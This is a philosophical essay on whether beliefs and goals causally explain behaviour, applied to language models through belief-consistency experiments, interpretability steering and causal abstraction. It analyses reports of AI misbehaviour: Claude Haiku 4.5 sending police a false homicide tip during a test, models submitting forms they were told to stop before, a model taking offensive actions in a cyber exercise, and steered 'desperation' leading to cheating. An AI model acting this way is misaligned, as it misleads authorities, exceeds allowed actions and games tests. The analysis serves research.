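Others have questioned the argument. Barrett (2014), in *Functional analysis and mechanistic explanation*, argues that a psychological explanation can have force even when we know nothing about the neurons. *Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question* objects that Piccinini and Craver support a claim about what functional analyses are with considerations about what they should be. Povich, on the other side, agrees with Weiskopf that a good explanation should let us answer questions about what would have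 happened if things had been different and help us control the outcome, but they disagree about which models do this.

Rumana makes the most useful suggestion, that the answer depends on what we are trying to explain. Sternberg found that people took equally long to answer whether or not the number had been on the list. He inferred that they checked the whole list every time, since stopping at a match would have made them quicker when there was one. This explains why the times were the same rather than different, and it is hard to see what a description of neurons would add. But if we want to explain everything about one person's response on one occasion, every detail that made a difference to it is relevant, including the structure of the brain.

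The husband's explanation is therefore complete as an answer to why his wife took the umbrella instead of leaving it, but only a sketch of everything that made a difference to that particular movement, down to the angle of her thumb. A sketch can still describe real causes. Piccinini and Craver put psychological and neuroscientific explanations together because they thought both described the same mechanisms. If they are right, the husband has roughly described part of what moved her hand. Once scientists had filled in the sketch, it would still include the fact that her belief is about rain if it covered how the state in her brain depends on the weather, but perhaps not if it covered only what happens inside her body.

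### A numb hand and a changed brain

One morning the woman hears rain, says she had better take her umbrella, and can't close her hand on it. She has slept on her arm, and the pressure has stopped a nerve from carrying signals to her muscles. Her belief and desire are the same as on any other wet morning, so they can't explain why she can't grip the umbrella this time.

If her husband relied on beliefs and desires alone, he might conclude that she secretly wanted to get wet. This would fit what she did, but it would be false. Someone who knows about the nerve can explain the failure and predict that her other hand will work, that the feeling will soon return, and that telling her again that it's raining won't help.

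Dennett wrote in *Intentional Systems* that we can predict malfunctions only from the physical stance. This goes slightly too far. Anyone who has noticed that a clock loses ten minutes a day can predict when its alarm will ring without opening it, and the husband may know that his wife forgets her umbrella whenever she is tired. But neither observation explains the failure. Dennett was right that nobody is perfectly rational or immune to fatigue, and that after some breakdowns we can't clearly describe a person in terms of beliefs and desires, just as we can't draw the wiring diagram of a partly melted amplifier.

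Her belief moves her hand only when the nerve is working, so the numb hand doesn't show that the belief has no effect on other mornings. Similarly, if a mechanic finds that a car failed to stop because its brake cable had snapped, he concludes that the pedal works only when the cable is intact, not that pressing it never stops cars.

Now suppose that over the following year some of the neurons that realised her belief die and others take over their function. She hears rain, believes that it is raining and takes her umbrella as she always has. Her daughter, who lived abroad that year, asks why she still does it. A neuroscientist could truthfully describe the neurons that were active before and the different ones that are active now. The daughter would learn a lot about her mother's brain, but she might conclude that her mother now had a new reason for taking an umbrella.

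Rescorla gave a similar example from economics. The gears in banknote presses and the locks on cargo ships in some sense helped produce high inflation, but mentioning them would make the explanation worse. The husband can tell his daughter that her mother still dislikes getting wet and still notices when it rains. This answer would be useless to a neurologist who wanted to know how the mother's brain had made up for the lost cells. The neurologist would start with the details that misled the daughter.

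## Whether beliefs and goals explain the behaviour of AI systems

Engineers can list everything in a language model that affects its output, which no neurologist could do for the mother's brain. A language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Engineers can copy every number that determines its output and run it again on the same input or with a single word changed. They can do this without understanding how those numbers produce the output. But nobody doubts that a mechanism produces it, so any beliefs and goals must explain the system's behaviour alongside that mechanism.

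### Sentences in a memory file

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that some AI systems have beliefs and desires. Their main examples are language agents, which combine a language model with a program that stores text and feeds some of it back to the model. In 2023 Park and colleagues built agents of this kind and put them in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent worked in roughly this way:

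1. A short text described its occupation, relationships and goals.
2. As it moved around the town, the program recorded what it observed as sentences in a file called the memory stream.
3. The language model scored these sentences for importance and picked out the relevant ones.
4. It drew general conclusions from them and wrote a plan for the day, which also went into the file.
5. The agent acted on the plan and revised it when something unexpected happened.

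One agent's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited every resident, asked what they would like to do at the party and used their answers in its plans.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose that an agent believes something if its memory stream, a text file, contains a sentence with that content, and desires something if the file contains a sentence such as "You desire that there be a party". The memory stream closely resembles Fodor's belief box and desire box, except that anyone can read the file. We can also delete the sentence about the party and see whether the agent still sends invitations.

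If the agent wouldn't have sent the invitations without the stored sentence, the sentence helped to cause them. But the language model receives only a string of characters, as the card machine receives only a pattern of holes, so this doesn't show that the sentence's meaning had any effect. The card machine's owners can change what a card means just by deciding to, but the owners of Smallville can't make "party" mean "funeral" for the agent, because the model has learned how people use the word and would go on planning music and games. Whether this learning makes the sentence about parties, or only relates the word "party" to other words, depends on which theory of content is right.

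The file can't contain all of the agent's beliefs either. The agent acts as if it believes that guests need to know when a party starts, but this presumably isn't written in the file. If it has this belief, the numbers inside the language model must implement it.

### Which theories count the agent as a believer

Dennett's view clearly supports the argument, because the goal of holding a party makes sense of a long series of conversations that would otherwise have little in common. Narrow dispositionalism clearly supports it too, since it holds that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. Neither theory requires a particular internal structure. Representationalism does require one, because it holds that beliefs are internal representations with the right role, but a stored sentence that guides planning seems a good candidate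 for such a representation.

Other theories require conscious experience. Eric Schwitzgebel holds that a belief includes dispositions to have certain experiences as well as dispositions to act and reason. On his view, an agent that acted and reasoned as believers do but felt nothing would be a borderline case. On the hedonic theory of desire, to want a party is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems there will be one, so an agent without feelings wants nothing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that we could know that visiting aliens had beliefs and desires without knowing whether they were conscious. Their reply is plausible for belief, but it won't persuade someone who thinks desire requires feeling.

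On some theories, a system can also lack beliefs because of what it is made of or how it is organised. John Searle thought that understanding requires the specific causal powers of biological neurons, as Choi (2026) recounts in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*. Anyone who accepts multiple realisation will want to know which of those powers matter and why silicon can't have them. Block gave a better reason to consider how a system works inside. He imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Choi calculates that for 100-word conversations with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the table would need 10^400 entries, so nobody could build it. But if the machine existed, it would talk like a person without thinking about anything it said. So behaviour alone may not be enough for belief, even if the material makes no difference.

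### The objection that AI systems are just mechanisms

Christian List, who developed the difference-making account of causation with Menzies, argues in *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025) that AI systems could have free will. To have it, they would need to be intentional agents, have alternatives to choose from, and act as they do because of their intentional states. List borrows Dennett's intentional stance but uses it differently. He holds that if we can explain a system well by its beliefs and goals, this is evidence that it has them, but isn't what having them consists in, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but isn't what that ability consists in.

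List considers the objection that, although it may be useful to talk as if AI systems were agents, they are really just mechanistic devices whose algorithms leave no room for agency. He replies that the usefulness of such talk is itself evidence that they are agents, and that a correct description of an algorithm doesn't make a higher-level description incorrect. We explain how a person votes by what she wants, although she is also a biophysical system in which neurons fire. Software engineers likewise describe a computer as running applications, although it is also a set of circuits.

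This is a good answer to the critic's use of "just", because the same argument would imply that people have no beliefs either. But it only removes an objection, and List still needs evidence that beliefs and goals are the right higher-level description of a given AI system. A spreadsheet also has a higher-level description, in terms of cells and formulas, and nobody thinks that it has beliefs.

On List's account of causal control, the goal itself has to make the difference to what the system does, not some detail of how the system stores it. Suppose the Smallville agent plans a party when its file says "You want to hold a party" but not when it says "You would like to throw a party". The wording would then make the difference, not the goal that the two sentences share. Some critics think that language models are like this. They point out that a model may answer inconsistently when someone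 rephrases a question, and suggest that it has no stable states that could count as beliefs. List follows Levinstein and Herrmann in treating this question as largely empirical.

### Sixteen questions about one patient

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this by asking models many questions about the same uncertain fact. They then checked whether a single number, which they interpreted as the model's degree of belief, could predict the answers. They used three kinds of case:

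- From a patient's clinical and demographic details, the model had to judge whether the patient had chronic kidney disease.
- From the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to identify a hidden enemy, it had to judge whether a certain player was the werewolf.
- From the description of a social science experiment, it had to judge which of two conditions produced the higher average result.

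There were 500 cases of each kind and sixteen questions about each case. One question asked for a numerical probability, and two asked the model to choose among five categories. The other thirteen asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient. Twelve of these also included one of three kinds of guidance on when to act: an instruction to act if the probability was above one third, a statement that missing a real case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or a description of acting as a bet that would win two points or lose one. Under all three, anyone who wants the best average result should act when the probability is above one third. Smolin and Wilder also used versions with thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%.

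They called the degree of belief z, a number between 0 and 1. They assumed that the probabilities a model states vary randomly around z, and that its decisions follow this rule:

log-odds of acting = α + β × log-odds of z, where β is greater than 0

The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)). Because β is positive, a stronger belief always makes the model more likely to act. α and β together set a threshold, the value of z at which the model is as likely to act as not, and β determines how sharply its behaviour changes there. Suppose the threshold is one third. If β is 1, a model with a z of 0.2 acts 33% of the time, and one with a z of 0.6 acts 75% of the time. If β is 4, the figures are 6% and 99%.

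The rule has to be this simple for the test to be informative. If we can decode a number however we like, it can encode any sixteen answers, just as we can always find a belief and a desire that fit a lectern's behaviour.

Smolin and Wilder estimated α and β for each question from one set of cases. For new cases, they inferred z from a model's answers to some of the questions and used it to predict the others. They tested nine models, including the small Gemma 3 4B, the mid-sized Qwen3 32B and the much more capable GPT-5.6 Terra. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked two cases in the right order 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and accounted for 60–90% of the variation in the answers. The weaker models were much less predictable, and predictability generally rose with capability.

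The rule also predicted decisions for kinds of question and case that Smolin and Wilder had not used to fit it. They fitted a version of the rule to two of the three ways of telling the model when to act, in two of the three domains, and then predicted decisions for the third way in the third domain. For the best models, the rankings were still nearly perfect, and the predictions accounted for roughly 60–80% of the variation. Accuracy fell considerably for weaker models.

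Asking a capable model for a probability measured z well. In the best models, that one answer gave over 90% of the predictive performance that Smolin and Wilder got from all the other answers together. Weaker models were less consistent. For example, many needed a higher z to act when the question described acting as a bet. People who dislike risk do this too, so it doesn't show that the models had no beliefs. Smolin and Wilder suggest that even these models can have degrees of belief, but don't always hold them as probabilities.

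### What the single number leaves open

These results count strongly against the idea that capable models give unrelated answers to differently worded questions. They don't show that z corresponds to a single state inside a model. Suppose each of the sixteen questions sets off a separate process, and these processes all weigh a patient's age and blood pressure in similar ways. A single number would then predict all the answers, although nothing in the model represented that number. The card machine raised the same problem, since a machine with a separate wire for each card could follow the same six rules.

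Training could make sixteen separate processes agree, though they would be unlikely to agree by chance. Good answers to different questions about one patient are consistent with each other, so a model that had learned to answer each question well would look as if it had a single belief. This might partly explain why more capable models were more predictable.

It wouldn't matter to Dennett whether the model had one process or sixteen, provided it wasn't a mere lookup table, but the difference matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know whether a belief causes the answers. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that language models have beliefs. They also warn that models may implement beliefs quite differently from people.

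Another experiment by Smolin and Wilder comes closer to testing for a cause. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason in writing about a case before answering. These models choose words partly at random, so their reasoning about the same case varied. The researchers collected five pieces of reasoning for each case and asked for a probability several times after each one. About half the variation in the probabilities for a given case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Probabilities also generally predicted decisions better when both followed the same reasoning.

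Since the case and the model stayed the same, the written reasoning must have caused these differences. It changed both what the models reported and what they decided, as a change of belief would. But the text could have affected each answer separately, and we would have to look inside the model to find out whether it affected both through a single internal state. The experiment also suggests that we should sometimes ascribe a belief to one run of a model rather than to the model in general, since runs of the same model can reach different conclusions.

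### The false police tip

Smolin and Wilder usually told the models what to aim for, so they only had to infer what the models believed. When a system does something nobody expected, we may have to infer its goal as well. For example, on 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving personal data or sending anything "destructive", but did not forbid it to submit forms. One page was about a murder and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street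 named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch. The page contained no description of the killer. The model left the name and contact fields blank and submitted the form. The police system marked the tip as spam, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions by its models, including the submission of a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic wrote that the model "appears to have only been producing example content for the task" (quoted in Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive*, 2026). The headline of Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026) describes the same act in terms that suggest deceit, with the model posing as a person who might know something about the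 case.

None of these is a mechanistic explanation. "It completed the form" implies the least about the model's states, only that the model had a task and a form and produced the kind of text that people write in such forms. "It meant to deceive" also implies that the model represented the sighting as false, expected someone to read about it, and chose its words so that the reader would believe it. Anthropic's explanation lies between the two, since it implies that the model treated the text as a sample and not as testimony.

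If these explanations are causal, they should predict how behaviour differs when something changes. An experimenter could test this by showing the same model a copy of the page many times, changing one thing each time.

| Change to the test | It was completing the form | It was writing an example | It meant to deceive the police |
|---|---|---|---|
| The page says that nobody reads the tips | Submits a similar tip | Submits a similar tip | Has no reason to submit one |
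| The form has a box for marking an entry as a test | No clear prediction | Ticks the box | Leaves the box empty |
| The page says that a detective will act on every tip | Submits a similar tip | Stops, or says that the tip is invented | Submits a similar tip |

Each prediction depends on further assumptions. For instance, a model that was writing an example would stop in the third case only if it also had an aim that misleading a detective would frustrate. Predictions about people also depend on further assumptions, as Davidson pointed out. But an experimenter can run the model hundreds of times with the same starting conditions, which nobody can do with a human witness.

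The known facts only weakly favour the more innocent explanations. A liar who wanted the police to follow up a tip would probably leave contact details, and this tip had none. But the instructions forbade the model to enter personal data, which could also explain the blank fields. The tip mentioned a description that wasn't on the page, which suggests that the model was imitating typical witness statements rather than making up a careful lie about this case. Novaknown also cites a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents submitted twenty incomplete visa applications through a State Department form. A tendency to fill in forms would help explain both incidents, whereas a wish to mislead detectives would explain only the tip.

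Novaknown also reports that Anthropic attributed the tip to "persistence". According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic uses this word for most of the behaviour it disclosed. It defines persistence as working around a restriction when the model can't complete a task as given. The tip doesn't fit this definition well, because no instruction prevented the model from submitting the form.

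In another test that Novaknown describes, Anthropic told Claude to fill in forms but stop before the final step. Claude submitted several anyway, and Anthropic explained that Claude had expected a further confirmation page. This explanation relies on a false belief, and it would be easy to test. If it is right, Claude should stop more often when the button is labelled "Submit now: there is no confirmation page".

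Anthropic tried a test of this kind on a different model, Claude Mythos 5, which had taken offensive actions during a cybersecurity exercise. One possible explanation was that the model believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that it was not in one. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. This is evidence that the belief alone does not explain its behaviour, though the model might still have thought it was probably in a simulation.

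The tip was false and concerned a real murder, so the police had reason to object to it whatever caused it. The cause matters more to anyone trying to prevent another false tip. A rule against submitting forms might have been enough if the model was only completing the form, but would have left it free to look for another way if it wanted to mislead the police. Where the two explanations predict the same behaviour even on altered pages, any further evidence for choosing between them would have to come from the model's internal states.

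## Testing the causal role of content inside a neural network

When a language model processes a text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer until it can choose the next word. If the model represented its police tip as false, its activations presumably carried that content. Researchers look for such states in three steps, which Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates with work by Kenneth Li and colleagues on a network that plays the board game Othello:

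1. They trained a probe, a simple program that sorts activations into classes, to recognise when there was a black piece on square e4.
2. They altered the activations for a position with a black piece on e4 so that the probe would class the piece as white.
3. They looked at the network's next moves, which now suited a board with a white piece there.

The first step shows only that the activations carry information about the board, not that the network uses it. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that registers whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine, but has no connection to anything later in the network. A probe could read the gender from this neuron perfectly, but removing the neuron would never change the output.

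The second step has a weakness too, because any large disturbance may change what a model writes. Careful experimenters therefore also try a random change of the same size, and check that the output changes in the specific way they would expect from the new content.

### The capital of the state that contains Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have reached the answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it might have learned to go straight from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin".

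Single neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a second model to imitate the first, with 30 million "features" in place of the neurons. Each feature is active for only a few inputs, which often have something obvious in common. The researchers labelled features by looking at the texts that activated them, then grouped features with related labels. In the imitation, the Dallas group activated a Texas group, which combined with a group for "capital" to favour the answer "Austin". A more direct route also bypassed the Texas group.

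The researchers tested this hypothesis on Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

For the main test, they ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features stood for California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". They also swapped in features for places that are not US states, but had to activate these more strongly to change the answer.

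This is much better evidence than a probe could provide. A random disturbance might have produced almost any word, so it would have been very unlikely to produce the capital of California. The researchers also fixed their labels and groups before they measured the effects, so they couldn't adjust them to fit the results.

But the experiment is one of the successes, and Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. Their imitation of the model is imperfect, and their interventions guarantee some of the predicted effects on other features, so they give most weight to the model's final output.

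### Plans, beliefs and emotions

The same researchers found something more like a goal when Claude wrote rhyming couplets. After a line ending in "grab it", Claude wrote one ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. Suppressing them there and activating a feature for "green" changed the probability of the second line's final word. The same change at any other point had no effect. The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

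*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test, which concerns beliefs. In each of five rounds, a model recommended one of three flights and then learned which one the user preferred. The user had fixed preferences about price, duration, departure time and number of stops. An ideal assistant would assign a probability to each possible set of preferences, update these probabilities after every round, and recommend the flight with the highest expected value for the user. The paper compares two versions of the model Gemma 2 9B, one trained on the ideal assistant's recommendations and the other on the users' actual choices.

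Probes could read beliefs about the user's preferences from the middle layers of both versions. To change such a belief, the researchers averaged the activations from 500 conversations that strongly supported a certain preference, and blended this average into the activations of a new conversation. They then worked out whether the ideal assistant would recommend a different flight with the new belief. A model did well only if it changed its recommendation when the ideal assistant would, and kept it otherwise. The version trained on the ideal assistant scored 77%, and the other scored 52%, which is close to chance. A random change of the same size to the activations had almost no effect.

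In the upper layers of the better version, the probe could still decode the belief, but changing it there no longer affected the recommendation. The weaker version also carried information that it didn't fully use. It agreed with the ideal assistant 69% of the time, but putting the beliefs decoded from it into the ideal assistant's formula raised agreement to 78%.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had little success steering a model through a maze by changing its activations. Their probe could predict quite well, from the activations just before the model moved, how settled its choice was. But when they pushed those activations towards a particular move, the model made that move only 3.6% of the time, no more often than after a random push. Adding a sentence to its written reasoning that recommended a different move worked far better.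 The probe measured how settled the choice was, not which move the model had chosen, so the push targeted a different property from the one the probe had decoded. The failure therefore doesn't show that the activations had no causal role.

There is also some evidence about emotions. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to a summary by Stanford's Luo Lab, the model began to cheat on a test when the researchers increased the activations for desperation. Cheating fits the label "desperation", but less tightly than "Sacramento" fits "California", because desperate people also give up or ask for help. A model could also represent desperation without being desperate, as a novelist can when writing about a desperate character.

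In all these experiments, researchers assume that they have changed one content and nothing else. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) shows that the activations for a model's beliefs can lie on a curved surface. Pushing them in a straight line may therefore change something else too, and researchers can better avoid this by following the curve. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that the same push can have opposite effects in different contexts, so a label that fits the push in one context may not fit it in another.

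### Matching an algorithm to a network

Researchers often want to test a whole algorithm rather than a single content. To do this, they use causal abstraction, checking whether changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing its proposed counterpart in the network.

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) explain this with a task that psychologists have given to infants and chimpanzees. The task presents two pairs of objects. The right answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does, and "no" if only one does. A natural algorithm first decides whether the left pair matches, then whether the right pair does, and then compares the results.

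Suppose every object is either a square, which we write as 1, or a circle, written as 0. Two small networks both give the right answer for all sixteen inputs:

- Network A computes the difference between the two left objects and the difference between the two right ones, ignoring minus signs. It answers "yes" if these are equal.
- Network B adds the first object to the third and the second to the fourth. It answers "yes" if the two sums add up to an even number.

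The two networks give the same answers, but we can tell them apart by intervening. We give both the input 1, 1, 0, 0, for which the answer is "yes". Then we take the value that is supposed to encode whether the left pair matches and replace it with its value for a different input. In network A we replace the left difference, and in network B we try replacing the first sum.

| Input that supplies the new value | Answer the algorithm predicts | Network A | Network B |
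|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 (left pair differs) | No | No | Yes |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 (left pair matches) | Yes | Yes | No |

In the first row, network A now has a left difference of 1 and a right difference of 0, so it outputs "no", as the algorithm does. Network B has two sums of 1, which add up to 2, so it still outputs "yes". *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that we can measure how well the algorithm describes a network by the proportion of such swaps on which the two give the same output, with 100% indicating an exact match.

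In trained networks, a variable seldom corresponds to a single neuron. Geiger and colleagues report that a network trained on this task did follow the natural algorithm, but that researchers could see this only after rotating the axes along which they measured its activations. They then treated certain combinations of neurons, rather than individual neurons, as variables.

### How much freedom a mapping should have

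A rotation is a simple mapping. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if researchers may use any reversible mapping, however complicated, then every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs it, given some fairly mild assumptions. The two most important are that no layer loses information about the input, and that for each possible output, every layer has some set of activations that would produce it.

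Under these assumptions, the activations identify the input, so the mapping can compute the value that the algorithm's variable should have. Every output can also be produced by some activations, so the mapping can select ones that give the answer the algorithm requires. The mapping then does the computation that the network was supposed to be doing. The proof would not apply to Network B, which loses information. Its two sums are the same for 1, 1, 0, 0 as for 1, 0, 0, 1, although the left pair matches only in the first. Sutter and colleagues argue that language models lose very little information.

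They also tested this on language models. In one task, a model reads a sentence that introduces Juana and Kristi and breaks off after saying that Kristi gave something "to". The model should continue with "Juana". With a flexible enough mapping, an algorithm for this task matched language models perfectly even when the models had random weights and couldn't do the task at all. Linear mappings, such as rotations, gave a nearly perfect match only once the model had finished training. Allowing only linear mappings would avoid the matches with random models, but nobody knows whether networks store everything linearly. This is the dilemma of the title, and it makes Searle's claim about the wall a practical problem for people who study real networks.

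One reply is to test the mapping on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained a mapping on some names and tested it on others, it failed. Geiger and colleagues base their answer on this kind of test. They accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements any algorithm that some mapping can match to it, but deny that every such claim is explanatory. If a child compares pairs of faces by first judging whether the faces in each pair match, we expect her to be able to compare pairs of arrows too. A mapping that has only memorised the original examples gives us no reason to expect success on new ones. This seems right, but it means that we learn little about how a network works from a perfect score on the original examples.

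Linear mappings can also mislead, as the 2026 paper on parasite features shows. Suppose a model stores the gender of a subject as a number g, which is −1 for "the man" and +1 for "the woman". A separate number n controls the verb, which is "is" when n is negative and "are" when n is positive. Both subjects are singular, so n is −1 for both. A researcher describes the same activations by g and the difference d = n − g, which is 0 for "the man". She then changes g to +1, its value for "the woman", and holds d at 0. Since n equals g + d, n also becomes +1, and the model outputs "are" after "the man". Gender seems to control the verb only because she held d fixed instead of n.

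Sutter and colleagues found linear mappings with this kind of effect in real models. One seemed to locate the step in which Llama 3.1 8B carries a one when adding two-digit numbers. Changing the supposed carry changed the model's answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81, as expected if the mapping was right. But when they deleted the two dimensions the mapping had picked out, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before. This suggests that the model wasn't using those dimensions to carry, though it isn't conclusive, because models can sometimes make up for a missing part.

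The Dallas experiment is less vulnerable to this objection. The Texas features were active before anyone intervened, and they weakened when the researchers suppressed the Dallas features. This suggests that the Texas features were part of how the model normally produces "Austin".

### Keeping a log of a system's thoughts

Even so, a feature for Texas is not yet a belief. Chalmers points out that a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active might be representing either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". It also matters whether the system has a proposition as a goal or merely believes it. He therefore proposes propositional interpretability, which explains an AI system in terms of its attitudes to whole propositions.

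His long-term aim is a "thought log", a running list of a system's most important attitudes. For a chess program, it might record the goal to win, a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal to make it, and then the move. A log of the false police tip could show whether the model's goal was to complete a form or to make a detective believe something.

Nobody can yet produce such a log. Probes have to look for one proposition at a time, and most features correspond to concepts rather than propositions. The reasoning that models write out is often a poor guide to what produced their answers. Chalmers also describes an experiment in which researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, but it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". It is hard to say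 that this model believed the tower was in Rome.

Attitudes are also difficult to identify. In the flight experiment, a model might recommend cheap flights because it believes the user wants them or because it wants to sell them. To distinguish these explanations, we could ask it to recommend the flight the user would like least. A model with the belief should then choose an expensive one.

Chalmers requires AI systems to have only "generalised" attitudes, which even a thermostat might have, and doesn't insist that the systems have minds. If the contents of these attitudes depend on a system's surroundings, as Putnam's argument suggests, the log of them could include facts about those surroundings or use descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here".

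### Whether the label matters

Suppose we call the Texas features group 1 and the California features group 2. We can then say that suppressing group 1 and activating group 2 made Claude write "Sacramento", and this leaves out nothing that happened inside the machine. We could even have predicted the result, because group 2 came from a run that ended with the same word. The experiment therefore shows that the vehicle has a causal role, but it doesn't yet show that the content has one.

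The label "California" becomes useful when we ask the model new questions. If group 2 represents California, the same swap should make the model name Los Angeles as the state's largest city. Someone who knew the features only by number could also predict this, but she would have to run the Oakland version of each new question first. She also couldn't apply what she had learned to another model, where different features would represent California. Fodor claimed that laws about content have this advantage.

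Content can also pass List and Menzies's test of making a difference. If many different activation patterns for California led to "Sacramento", and patterns for other states led to other capitals, the answer would depend on which state was represented, not on the exact pattern. The flight experiment provides some evidence of this kind. The average activation pattern from 500 conversations probably matched none of the individual patterns exactly, yet it often changed the recommendation as expected from the new belief. Still, a region of activation space that included all these patterns would pass the same test, just as the average firing rates did in the experiments on monkeys.

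To separate the content's effect from the region's, we would have to change what the activations represent without changing the activations themselves. An identical network on Twin Earth, trained on identical texts about a different California, would write the same word after the same swap. So this kind of intervention can show that a vehicle has an effect and, with enough variations, that its content is relevant to that effect, but not that the content has a further effect of its own.

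Chalmers accepts that an algorithmic explanation will often predict a system's behaviour better than one that appeals to content. But he thinks it would be hard for people to follow, would miss generalisations, and wouldn't show why the system acted as it did. The difficulty is a fact about us, and someone who regards content as a gloss could agree with it. However, we also need content to call an answer a mistake, as when Claude answered a question about Dallas as if Dallas were in California.

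An engineer might be able to stop a model from sending false tips by suppressing a group of features identified by number. But to find the right group, she would have to know which features are active when the model represents a statement as false.
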